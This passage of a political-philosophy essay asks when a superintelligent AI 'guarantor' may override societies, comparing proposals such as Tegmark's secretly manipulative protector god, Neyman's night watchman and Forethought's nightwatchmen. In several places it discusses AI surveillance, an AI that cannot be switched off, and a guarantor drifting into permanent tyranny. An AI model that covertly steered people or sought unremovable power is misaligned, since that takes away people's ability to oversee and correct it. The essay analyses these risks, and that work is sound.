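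The space researcher Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, applies this reasoning to a civilisation spread across the galaxy. Stone lists dangers that might spread from one star system to all the others. They include self-copying machines that attack any civilisation they find, and vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the basic state of space that would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Settling other star systems, which people usually think of as insurance, might not protect against these dangers as it would against an asteroid hitting Earth. Stone argues that, with enough independent civilisations and enough time, somebody will almost inevitably set off such a disaster.

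In a sequel, *What to do in a vulnerable universe* (2026), Stone quotes Ord's comment that if people settled 100 billion star systems, then for dangers with no defence the galaxy would undergo "100 billion centuries worth of this risk per century". Ord also thinks that settling more places makes humanity safer at first and more vulnerable later. A simple model from the discussion of Stone's first post shows how. Each settled planet has a 10 percent chance per century of destroying only itself and a one in a million chance of destroying everyone, and any surviving planet can resettle the dead ones. With one planet, the chance of extinction is 10 percent per century, and with two it is about 1 percent. The risk is lowest at about six planets, at 7 in a million. After that, each new planet adds more risk than it removes, and with a million planets the risk reaches 63 percent.

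These sums assume that the planets' risks are independent, which may be wrong. *The Precipice*, Ord's book on existential risk, warns in a passage quoted by *Space settlement and the time of perils* that dangers such as war, tyranny and bad values are correlated across planets. The risks are also correlated because we don't know whether some dangers are physically possible. Perhaps nobody anywhere can cause vacuum decay. Stone puts the probability that galaxy-ending dangers are real at somewhere between 20 and 70 percent, depending on the day. If the probability is 20 percent, the total risk from these dangers can't exceed 20 percent, even with a trillion civilisations. For 1,000 domains that would each run a 0.1 percent risk if the danger is real, the total is about 13 percent. That is much less than the 63 percent calculated by assuming independence, but it is still a large risk.

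### Watching everyone

A guarantor worried about a danger of this kind has to inspect every society, including those with only simple technology, because it cannot wait until it knows which one is dangerous. Stone's requirements for a galactic government are an extreme example. The government would have to know every route to a galaxy-ending disaster, observe any activity that might lead to one, and have the power to stop it. It would also have to be impossible to overthrow or evade. Stone admits that this sounds authoritarian and that some of the requirements basically describe God.

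Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes that every spacecraft leaving the solar system to found a colony carry a superintelligent AI, the nightwatchman, which would stay more powerful than anyone in the colony. It would have to act locally, because news of a crime in another galaxy could take millions of years to reach the solar system. Forethought expects fairly extensive surveillance and thinks the AI might need to monitor every large industrial facility in each star system.

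The spillover-only rule could permit much more interference than it first appears to. It was supposed to keep the guarantor out of a society's internal affairs, but if a few people anywhere could kill everyone, anything people do in private might fall within the guarantor's authority. The guarantor could read everybody's letters and truthfully say that it did so only to protect outsiders.

How much a guarantor needs to monitor depends on how hard the catastrophe is to cause. Stone suggests that triggering vacuum decay, if it is possible, might take at least the energy of a star. A guarantor could watch for that without monitoring people's homes. A pathogen that a graduate student could make with mail-order equipment would require much closer surveillance, but even then the guarantor could control the sale of the equipment before searching homes. So the guarantor should have to show, for each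 thing it watches, that someone could use it to cause a catastrophe.

Some readers of Stone's first post objected that people would find a way to enforce laws in space well before they needed to, perhaps with AI monitors like Forethought's. Others thought that a well-defended star system could survive most of the weapons on the list, and Stone now leans towards thinking defenders have the advantage. If societies can defend themselves against self-replicating machines, the guarantor has less reason to search every society for people who might build them. But nobody has proposed a good defence against vacuum decay.

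*Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* replies to Phil Torres's earlier argument that space colonies would endanger one another, and calls this Hobbesian picture largely flawed. It argues that the greater danger is that people will take such arguments too seriously and delay or prevent a flourishing future in space. Stone also sees reason for optimism, since most of the danger disappears if advanced civilisations tend to reach the same moral conclusions, or at least agree not to run experiments that could destroy the universe.

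A guarantor that can see and stop everything is dangerous too. Forethought warns that a fault shared by all the nightwatchmen could be disastrous, and would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only a narrow code. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that an all-seeing guarantor becomes a permanent tyrant. Accepting that risk looks reasonable if it lets us escape a 63 percent chance of extinction, but terrible if the chance of extinction is only 0.1 percent. The estimates are so uncertain that a guarantor eager for power could easily choose the ones that suit it.

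### A society that ends itself

The Shakers, a Christian sect that flourished in the United States in the nineteenth century, forbade their members to have sex. They had several thousand members at their height and kept their numbers up by taking in converts and orphans. Only a handful are left. It is sad that their way of life has almost disappeared, but hardly anyone thinks the government should have made them have children.

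The childless society is much larger than the Shakers, but its end would not be an existential catastrophe either, since nearly everyone on earth would remain. If all 10 million members freely agree, and each can change her mind, their consent seems to settle the matter for the living. Outsiders may mourn the language and could ask to record it, but they have no claim that its speakers must have children to keep it alive.

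A guarantor should be much more suspicious of a society's quick end than of a slow one. In November 1978, more than 900 members of an American sect, the Peoples Temple, died at their settlement at Jonestown in Guyana, nearly all from cyanide. Their leader, Jim Jones, called it "revolutionary suicide". But about a third of the dead were children, armed guards stood around the crowd, and some of the adults probably did not take the poison willingly. A guarantor that had taken Jones's word that the group consented would have let a massacre happen.

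A guarantor could reasonably stop any mass suicide until it had spoken to each person alone, because nobody can withdraw consent after taking cyanide. It should get the children out at once. If members instead agree to die out by having no children, forty years of childlessness leaves plenty of time for private interviews and second thoughts. The guarantor has no similar reason to stop that agreement, so long as members can leave or change their minds and have children.

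### People who will never exist

The descendants the childless society would have had might still seem to have a complaint. With a steady population, the society would have had 125,000 births a year, so over a century the agreement prevents about 12.5 million lives. Most of them would probably have been worth living.

The non-identity problem makes it hard to say that founders who ruin the soil harm their hungry descendants, because those descendants would not otherwise have existed. Some philosophers answer that we can still wrong such people. Schmidt and Barrett report that many think we owe it to future people not to bring them into existence in very bad conditions, or where others will violate their rights. Some think we owe duties to whoever lives later, even if we don't know who that will be.

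Neither answer helps with extinction, because both apply only if somebody comes to exist. Schmidt and Barrett ask, "To whom have we acted unjustly if none come to exist?" The hungry descendants can complain of their hunger, but the childless society leaves no descendants who could complain.

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns takes the same view of human extinction in general. She considers four reasons it might be wrong: it would stop millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and cause them psychological trauma. She applies contractualism, which holds roughly that an act is wrong if individuals could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. People who never exist cannot reject anything, and the end of civilisation does not in itself give any individual a complaint. So she accepts only the pain, death and trauma of existing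 people as reasons. If she is right, the childless society wrongs nobody by ending itself, provided its last members can cope with being the last.

Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) disagree in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*. They think people who might exist can have a claim to exist. They draw on Parfit's idea that coming into existence can be good for a person even though it is not better for her than never existing, because never existing would not have been good, bad or neutral for her. Such claims need not be as strong as those of people already alive.

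Even if each possible person's claim counted for only a hundredth of a living person's claim to life, the agreement would be as bad as 1,250 deaths a year. But a guarantor could satisfy these claims only by forcing women into 125,000 unwanted births a year, which would itself be an atrocity. The same claims would also give it grounds to override any country with a low birth rate, and perhaps any couple that stops at two children.

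If the aim is only that enough people should live, the guarantor does not need the childless society to have children. About 130 million babies are born worldwide each year, so outsiders could make up the difference by having one more child for every thousand they have now. The guarantor could encourage this by making childcare cheaper. If everyone on earth stopped having children, there would be no outsiders to make up the difference.

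### When the domain is all of humanity

Suppose a superintelligent AI has promised to leave humanity alone, and the promise treats the whole species as one protected domain. If two governments then start a nuclear war that will kill everybody, the pure spillover-only rule gives the AI no ground to stop it, because all the victims live inside the domain. Yet the same rule might let a human guarantor raid a laboratory over a 1 in 100,000 chance of harm to outsiders.

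The result depends entirely on where the borders are. If the 1,000 domains that together have a 63 percent chance of destroying humanity merged into one, the laboratories and the people in danger would be the same, but there would be no human outsiders, so the guarantor would lose its ground for acting against any of the laboratories. On the pure rule, a single promise to leave humanity alone is therefore far more dangerous than a thousand separate promises to its parts.

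A defender of the rule could argue that future people are outsiders, since they live in another time much as foreigners live in another place. This argument works when people now alive bury nuclear waste that will poison somebody in the year 3000, but it does not work for extinction. If the guarantor does nothing, there will be no future people for it to have failed. If it acts, future people will exist, but nobody will have harmed them by causing extinction.

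The guarantor could instead drop the idea of harm and say that humanity's survival is valuable in itself. The philosopher Johann Frick defends a view of this kind. Schmidt and Barrett distinguish duties we owe to someone from duties to bring about good results, which we owe to nobody in particular, and a duty to prevent extinction might be of the second kind. They also set out an argument that when enough is at stake, good results outweigh most other considerations. That argument is plausible for a nuclear war, but interfering on these grounds gives up the spillover-only rule, because the guarantor would be acting to improve the world rather than to protect outsiders.

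It could also justify almost anything. Schmidt and Barrett cite an estimate by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that we should expect about 100 trillion future people if humanity stays on Earth. A guarantor that accepted this figure would value a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of extinction at 100 million lives. By this calculation, it could justify killing 99 million people to achieve that reduction.

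*Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) gives a reason to distrust such sums. Thorstad argues that high estimates of existential risk tend to weaken the case for preventing any one catastrophe, because another is likely to follow. If the risk of extinction stays at 10 percent a century, humanity can expect to survive nine more centuries on average. At 10 billion lives a century, that is 90 billion lives, and a one in a million reduction in risk saves about 90,000 of them in expectation. That is still many people, but a thousand times fewer than before. So a guarantor cannot justify drastic measures by saying both that the world is extremely dangerous and that saving it once will secure trillions of lives, unless it can also show that the danger will soon pass.

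Dissenters offer a better solution. Among 8 billion people, somebody will always object to extinction. If 99.9999 percent agreed to stop having children, about 8,000 would still refuse. The pure rule does not protect them because they are insiders, but under the consent version any attempt to stop them from having children would be imposed harm. The guarantor could give the dissenters some land and protect them without forcing anyone else to have children, and 8,000 people are probably enough to keep the species going. They would then be outsiders, so even the pure rule would protect them from everybody else.

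As in the childless society, the guarantor can leave today's children free to choose whether to have children when they grow up. If they also decide against it, a guarantor that still wanted to save the species would have to force people to have children when everyone left had chosen not to. Even someone who thinks human extinction would be a terrible loss might reasonably hesitate to go that far.

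Other species could also count as outsiders, but this would be an unreliable way to protect people. A nuclear war would then be spillover harm, because it would kill billions of animals. But people slaughter roughly 80 billion land animals a year for food, so a guarantor that protected animals from humanity would have had a ground for an override long before the war. And if humanity died out peacefully, the guarantor might conclude that the animals were better off.

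The AI guarantor is itself an outsider, so the spillover-only rule would let it stop the war in self-defence if the war threatened its computers. If the computers were safe on the moon, the guarantor would have to let all eight billion people die. Their survival would therefore depend on where the computers were. Few people who accept the rule for neighbouring countries would accept it here.

The atrocity exception covers the nuclear war, which is a massacre on the largest possible scale. It may not cover a laboratory accident that kills 8 billion people, because nobody intends those deaths, just as nobody in the society without medicine is trying to kill the children. A promise to humanity as a whole therefore needs an exception for extinction that people impose on others without their consent, whether they mean to or not. Because this harm is internal, whoever drafts the promise has to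 admit that internal harm can justify an override.

### Permanent tyranny

A permanent worldwide tyranny would be an existential catastrophe even if it killed nobody. According to Schmidt and Barrett, the economist Bryan Caplan has argued that future technology such as AI surveillance and life extension might let dictators keep power for a very long time. Life extension might spare a ruler the aging that past tyrants faced, and AI that read every message might catch the kind of conspiracies their police missed.

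The same tyranny in a single domain would not be existential, since the rest of humanity would still be free. It would be internal harm to 10 million people, and under the pure rule the guarantor would not intervene. Yet life under it might be exactly the same as life under a global tyranny. In one respect it might even be worse, because the prisoners would know that there was a better world outside.

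Under the pure rule, whether the guarantor can act against a worldwide tyranny also depends on how the tyranny comes about. If one society sets out to conquer the others, it harms outsiders, and the guarantor can act. Once it has conquered everybody, no outsiders are left, so on a literal reading the guarantor can no longer act. The guarantor could answer that the conquered societies had their own promises and that conquest did not cancel them. But if humanity was a single domain from the start, and one party gradually took over its government, there were never any other promises to enforce.

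The usual arguments for letting people free themselves are weaker when a tyranny is permanent. Mill thought that a people would keep its liberty only if it had won the struggle for it, and Walzer wanted to leave Nicaraguans time to build their own coalition. Neither reason applies to people who can never win. Waiting also does more harm each year, because more people would be born into the tyranny. A guarantor should therefore be more willing to act against a tyranny that will never end than against an equally harsh one that might fall in ten years.

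It is hard to tell a permanent tyranny from a temporary one. In January 1989, the East German leader Erich Honecker said that the Berlin Wall would still be standing in fifty or even a hundred years if the reasons for it remained. It opened that November. An outside power that had invaded because it thought the tyranny was permanent would have started a war, quite possibly a nuclear one, over a government with less than a year left. New technology might make permanence easier to recognise, for example if an AI system had taken over the police and nobody could switch it off. In less clear cases, a guarantor could still do a great deal by keeping the border open, letting news in, and refusing to let anyone sell the rulers the surveillance equipment they would need to make their rule permanent.

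Ten million people might vote unanimously to hand their government to an AI that nobody could ever remove, hoping it would govern better than they had. Mill's remark about the man who sells himself into slavery applies here. He wrote that the principle of freedom cannot require that a person should be "free not to be free". The voters would give up all their later choices in a single act and bind children who never voted. The guarantor could let the AI govern anyone who still wanted it to, while protecting everyone's right to leave or to vote it out.

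The guarantor may be the most likely source of a permanent worldwide tyranny. It can already override every society, and if nobody can remove it, only its own restraint prevents it from ruling them all.

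## How proposed guarantors draw the line

If only a guarantor's own restraint keeps it from ruling everyone, the instructions its builders give it matter a great deal. Several writers have sketched such instructions. Most of their guarantors are superintelligences, AIs far more capable than any person, and most are supposed to interfere as little as possible. The writers largely agree that a guarantor should prevent catastrophes that would spread to everyone, but they disagree much more about harm to a society's own members.

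### Tegmark's gatekeeper and protector god

In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes a dozen possible futures with advanced AI. In one, a superintelligence called the gatekeeper interferes only as much as it must to stop anyone from building a second superintelligence. Its builders would want this because the second one might have much worse goals and be impossible for people to control. The drawback, Tegmark notes, is that the gatekeeper holds back technology forever.

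The gatekeeper does even less than the spillover-only rule would allow. It would let the laboratory society leak its pathogen and let armies cross borders, since neither involves a new superintelligence. Its defenders can say that human governments would still deal with these threats. But governments often fail to do so, and the gatekeeper would do nothing about a genocide that it could easily stop.

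Tegmark's protector god can act on any internal harm. It knows and can do almost everything, and it tries to make people as happy as possible, but only in ways that leave them feeling in control of their own lives. It hides so well that many people doubt it exists. It might make a torturer's car break down on the way to work, but it has to let some preventable suffering continue, because people would notice if every torturer's car broke down. A slave could reasonably ask why other people's feeling of control matters more than her freedom. Since the protector god works in secret, no society could tell whether it was keeping a promise not to interfere.

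The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay "Being nicer than Clippy" (2024) gives a reason to want more than a feeling of control. Clippy is an imaginary AI that turns everything, including us, into paperclips. Carlsmith points out that a strict utilitarian with the same power might also use up our bodies and homes, to make as much happiness as possible. Giving our preferences some weight would not protect us, because a large enough gain would outweigh them. Decent people also respect boundaries, such as a neighbour's body and property, even when they could put the neighbour's garden to better use. On this view, a guarantor that secretly steers people wrongs them even if they end up happier, as Walzer's Swedes would have.

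But a guarantor can respect boundaries without leaving slaveholders alone. A slave's body is a boundary too, and her master has already crossed it. So Carlsmith's argument limits how a guarantor may treat people, but it does not show that a society's border matters more than the boundaries of the people inside. The argument is also harder to apply to new cases. If someone runs a conscious mind on a computer they own, respecting their property could mean abandoning the mind.

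### Alexander's right to leave

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander proposed a guarantor that involves no superintelligence in "Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism" (2014). In the essay, a wizard reveals an undiscovered archipelago and gives a ship to any group of like-minded people who want to found a colony. Each colony lives as it likes under a shared government called UniGov. Alexander argues that this lets people with incompatible ideals each live by their own, as long as everyone is free to leave.

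UniGov uses its army to stop colonies from invading one another. It also stops harmful side effects, such as carbon emissions that threaten other colonies. More unusually, it lets each colony decide how much contact to have with outside ideas, so nobody may broadcast television to a colony that doesn't want it. This treats unwanted persuasion as a harmful side effect, which seems too broad, since viewers can usually turn off the television.

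UniGov's most important internal job is to protect exit. Anyone who wants to leave their colony can get a free ticket out at a UniGov embassy. If the colony tries to stop them or threatens their family, UniGov responds with overwhelming force. Alexander thinks children need more protection, because they may not know they can leave or may feel too guilty to ask. So UniGov enforces strict laws on child-rearing and sends every child a teacher, who describes the other colonies and explains how to leave. The capital accepts anyone, so people who leave always have somewhere to go.

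These lessons would interfere a good deal with family life. The Amish fathers in *Yoder* would probably have minded them more than a five-dollar fine. But without the lessons, many children wouldn't know they had the right.

A right to leave does little for people who cannot use it. A man whose neighbours murder him in his sleep cannot go to the embassy, and a woman with advanced dementia may not understand what it is for. Alexander gives no separate rule against killing adults, though UniGov could say that murder prevents people from leaving. Okin worried about people who could reach the embassy but would lose their families by going. Alexander, perhaps exaggerating for effect, also imagines UniGov destroying a city that prevents someone from leaving. A police escort to the embassy would be better than destroying the city, which would kill many of the people the rule is meant to protect.

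### Neyman's night watchman

Eric Neyman, who works on AI alignment, proposes a peacekeeping superintelligence in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025). The name comes from the night-watchman state, in which the government does little more than protect people from violence and theft. The philosopher Robert Nozick popularised the idea. Neyman imagines the United States and China racing to build superintelligence, then agreeing to build this one together instead.

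Neyman's watchman would prevent invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and genocide, but would leave ordinary murders to national police. It would stop anyone from building a rival superintelligence that might threaten the peace, claiming large parts of space too early, or using extortion in negotiations between countries. Neyman also wants it to prevent permanent lock-in, such as a dictatorship that uses AI to stay in power. If Russia were about to invade Poland, the watchman would warn Russia that the invasion could not succeed. If Russia went ahead, the watchman would destroy Russia's weapons without injuring anyone.

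Neyman keeps the watchman's role narrow so that the major powers will accept it and people can make larger decisions later, when they are wiser and more secure. One commenter asked who could intervene if a state brutally oppressed its citizens. They also asked what would happen if a state began a genocide against a regional ethnic group that then tried to secede, and whether the watchman would let other powers step in. Neyman had already put genocide on the list, but the proposal does not say what the watchman would do about secession, or about oppression that falls short of genocide and does not threaten to become permanent.

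It matters whether other powers may step in, because a watchman that prevents every invasion also prevents every armed rescue. It would have stopped Vietnam from invading Cambodia to overthrow the Khmer Rouge, though it should also have stopped the Khmer Rouge's killing. If a government enslaves people without massacring them, and the watchman ignores slavery but turns back every foreign army, the slaves may be worse off than they would be without a watchman.

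Slavery may be missing from the list because some governments might otherwise refuse to sign. Neyman accepts that the treaty may need compromises, perhaps including an exception for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and is encouraged that the framers of the US Constitution managed to compromise over the slave trade. The human cost of war cannot explain the omission, since Neyman expects the watchman to disarm a country without hurting anyone.

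People inside a protected domain should find that example worrying. The framers barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and required states to return slaves who had escaped from other states. The slaves had no say in either decision. Neyman suggests that the watchman might settle unclear cases by working out a fair bargain among the world powers, in proportion to their power, and slaves would have no say in that bargain either.

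Neyman's own argument about space suggests a better principle. Suppose that in 1700 England had traded its claims in Canada to the other major powers for the whole Milky Way beyond Earth. Neyman thinks we should consider such a treaty illegitimate today, partly because the powers of 1700 did not speak for people living now. Slaveholders don't speak for their slaves, so a treaty that protects slaveholding has much the same defect.

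Other commenters discussed how to search for weapons without creating a police state. One suggested AI inspectors that look only for self-replicating weapons, such as engineered viruses. After each search, someone would wipe the inspector's memory of everything except its official report, so that it could not leak people's secrets. But an inspector that found a slave locked in a cellar, and no viruses, would report only that there were no viruses, and its memory of her would be wiped.

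A guarantor that searches every cellar would find any slaves held there, and would ignore them only if its builders had designed it to. The builders could instead let inspectors report a short, public list of other things, such as enslavement and preparations for a massacre. This would make the searches more intrusive, and another commenter already doubted that anyone would believe a promise to search only for weapons. Still, such a list seems better than making inspectors forget the slaves they find.

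Another commenter thought a global body with a monopoly on violence came alarmingly close to global authoritarianism, and preferred a future that emphasised freedom and faster progress on defensive technologies. The commenter was open to persuasion that several watchmen could work, perhaps with separate territories and free movement between them. People would then have a refuge if one watchman turned out badly, but only if somebody made each watchman let people leave.

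### Forethought's nightwatchmen

Forethought's nightwatchmen would travel with every colony ship and enforce a code of "respecting property rights, not destroying the universe, and not creating astronomical suffering". They would stop colonists from seizing other people's resources or wasting huge amounts of energy in a race to claim stars. Otherwise, the colonists could govern themselves however they wished.

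Forethought describes mass suffering within a single star system as a "negative externality", like a disaster that spreads from one system to others. But the victims may all live in that system, and people elsewhere may not know about them. The Security Council also used the language of spillover for mostly internal harm when it treated the Somali famine as a threat to international peace. It would be clearer to say that the code makes an exception for internal harm if there is enough of it.

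Forethought also suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once galaxies have drifted too far apart to affect one another, but admits that this would not prevent astronomical suffering. Any harm would then occur within a single galaxy, so a guarantor meant only to protect outsiders could shut down, although the reason to prevent suffering would be as strong as before.

Forethought has in mind a very high threshold for stopping suffering, many orders of magnitude above the amount caused by factory farming on Earth. Suppose that a slave suffers a thousand times as much as a farm animal. A million slaves would then suffer as much as a billion animals, or about an eightieth as much as the 80 billion land animals that people slaughter each year. On the same assumption, a billion miserable digital minds would suffer about 12 times as much as those 80 billion animals, which is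 probably still too little to count. The code would also apparently permit a colony to murder a million of its own people, since Forethought wants enforcement to target harms on a galactic scale.

A threshold for each star system would also be easy to evade. Someone who wanted to create a vast amount of suffering could spread it across a million systems and keep each just below the limit. The nightwatchmen would have to add up the suffering across systems, much as a guarantor has to add up small risks of extinction across many domains.

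Property rights might help the slaves if the code included self-ownership. Otherwise, slaveholders could claim their slaves as property and ask the nightwatchmen to return runaways. Forethought also suggests that the nightwatchmen could enforce voluntary contracts between people in different star systems. Such enforcement would need an exception, like the one Mill defended, for contracts of self-enslavement.

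Forethought favors a narrow code mainly because it may be impossible to change later. An expansive code could lock in one generation's mistakes, and we are lucky that no past government could make its laws permanent. That is a good reason not to fix most customs forever. But many of those past laws permitted slavery, so they also show what could go wrong if a permanent code didn't forbid it.

Reliability is also a weak reason to leave slavery out of the code. Forethought wants the expected number of failures across all civilisations and the whole future to be well below one. If there are 100 billion star systems, each nightwatchman's chance of ever failing would have to be less than 1 in 100 billion. That standard makes sense for a disaster that one colony could inflict on everyone, but a nightwatchman that caught 99 percent of slaveholders would still be far better than one that ignored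 them all. Forethought already accepts lower standards for things like tax evasion.

The code could change if, for example, everyone voted for a new prohibition. Forethought leaves open who would vote and how. If the vote had to be unanimous, the slaveholders could block a ban on slavery, and if only free colonists could vote, the slaves could not support one.

### The rules in *AI 2040*

Forethought took the idea of a nightwatchman on every probe from a supplement to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) recommend the scenario rather than predict it, and describe the supplement on space governance as speculative analysis.

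The supplement suggests using a nightwatchman to stop colonists from seizing resources that belong to others. It also discusses how people might use votes or markets to decide which other dangerous acts to prevent. Unlike Forethought's code, the scenario also has rules against slavery and torture, even when there are few victims. These rules address internal harm directly, so nobody has to argue that slavery in one star system harms another.

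The supplement concedes that even superintelligent AIs might need to think hard about what the rules cover, including what counts as a negative experience and whether such an experience might be acceptable if it were necessary for a very good life. A member of the team replied to a critic that the AIs might be good enough at philosophy to solve nearly all such problems, but agreed that making them that good may be very difficult. A guarantor does not need a perfect definition to act, since someone whose master can sell her and flog her for running away is a slave on any sensible definition.

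In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one reader worried about giving large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists. Another replied that the scenario had rules against slavery and torture, and that people might add exit rights, which it did not specify. The first reader thought such rules were poorly defined and far from sufficient. The second replied that the obvious alternative was an all-out struggle over whose values would win, and that religious toleration had worked better than most other arrangements people had tried. This is a good argument for letting a colony keep its faith, but it does not justify the colony in stopping people from leaving.

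A subtler danger is that believers may tell their AI assistants to keep them faithful. One commenter expects the practice to spread as people compete to show their loyalty. An adult who asks for this may be choosing it freely, but her daughter might have an AI tutor from birth that gently steers her away from every doubt. Nobody would enslave or torture the daughter, and the spaceport might be open, but she would never want to use it. The defender suggested forbidding permanent commitments unless people have some idea of what they are giving up. That would help the mother, but the daughter would need something more like Alexander's visiting teacher.

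Exit also requires somewhere to go. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* objects that the scenario lets people sell the claims to space it gives them, so the wealthy could end up owning most of it permanently. Since energy ultimately limits how long anyone can live, the owner of a thousand galaxies could live about a thousand times as long as the owner of one. The proposed remedy is to forbid people from selling their shares, just as the law forbids them from selling themselves into slavery. This would stop some trades that benefit both sides, but it would leave poor people with somewhere of their own. If private owners held every star system, a runaway slave would need one of them to let her in. The supplement also suggests possibly distributing space in stages, with a tenth now, a tenth in a century and another in a millennium. A guarantor could use some of the undistributed space as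 a refuge, like Alexander's capital.

Rules against torture may also fail to protect created minds. One criticism of *The Elysium Proposal*, a plan to give each person a separate utopia, concerns a rule that nobody may torture a created mind or create one that would not enthusiastically consent to existing. A clever AI that wanted to hurt a man called Steve could still design a mind that would gladly agree to exist and then suffer in ways Steve would find horrific. The mind's suffering, not Steve's horror, is a good reason for an override, whatever the AI designed the mind to agree to.

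### The proposals side by side

In this table, "unsaid" means that the proposal does not settle what the guarantor should do.

| Guarantor | Spillover harm | Existential risk | Atrocity | Blocked exit | Harm to created minds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander's UniGov | Stops invasion, dangerous emissions and unwanted broadcasts | Unsaid, but it could count as a harmful side effect | Unsaid for adults; strict laws protect children | Stops it by force | Unsaid |
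| Tegmark's gatekeeper | Ignores it | Stops only rival superintelligences | Ignores it | Ignores it | Ignores it |
| Tegmark's protector god | May stop it secretly | May stop it secretly | May stop it, if people still feel in control | May stop it secretly | Unsaid |
| Neyman's night watchman | Stops invasions and extortion between countries | Stops large catastrophes and dangerous rival superintelligences | Stops genocide; slavery unsaid | Unsaid | Unsaid |
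| Forethought's nightwatchmen | Stop seizure of others' resources and wasteful races | Stop anything that could destroy the universe | Stop only astronomical suffering | Unsaid | Stop only astronomical suffering |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues' rules | Stop seizure of others' resources | Leave further bans to votes or markets | Ban slavery and torture | Unsaid | Depends on what counts as slavery and torture |

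Only Alexander clearly protects members' freedom to leave. This may be because he starts with people who disagree about how to live, while Tegmark, Neyman and Forethought start with technologies that could kill everyone. Someone worried mainly about a disaster that spreads will think first about harm to outsiders, and may not ask whether a society's members can leave.

### Slaves and the last generation

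The gatekeeper would leave the slaveholding society alone, and Forethought's nightwatchmen apparently would too. Neyman's watchman would probably intervene only if the masters began a genocide or used AI to make their rule permanent. The protector god might help the slaves organise a revolt that appeared to succeed through remarkable luck. But people would notice if it freed all million of them overnight, so it might let slavery continue for years to protect its secret.

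Alexander's UniGov would let slaves leave, while the rules in *AI 2040* would ban slavery. Suppose UniGov opens an embassy in a society with a million slaves, and 700,000 leave. The other 300,000 stay because they can't bear to leave their parents or have learned from birth that they deserve no better. Their freedom to walk out at any time weakens their masters' power, but they may go on living much as before. The ban in *AI 2040* would end the masters' legal power over all million slaves at once, but if the border stayed sealed, the former slaves would be as trapped as everyone else. A guarantor that enforced both rules would free the slaves who stay and let anyone leave.

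The childless society would have less trouble with most of these guarantors, because it can die out without building a superintelligence, invading anyone or practising slavery or torture. UniGov would send teachers to the youngest members and fly those who wanted children elsewhere, and its laws on child-rearing could stop the adults from sterilising the young. The protector god is harder to predict. It might decide that more people would mean more happiness and arrange a few romances to increase the population. Even if everyone involved felt that they had chosen freely, Carlsmith's argument would give them a reason to object.

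The answers are harder to accept if all of humanity makes the same agreement. The gatekeeper would have no reason to interfere, and Forethought's code would not forbid it, because the universe would survive. UniGov could still take anyone who changed her mind to the capital. Neyman wants the watchman to prevent extinction-level catastrophes and permanent lock-in, but doesn't say whether an extinction that everyone has freely chosen counts as either. The watchman's builders would need to decide this in advance, because once the last generation is too old to have children, the watchman could no longer help anyone reverse the choice.
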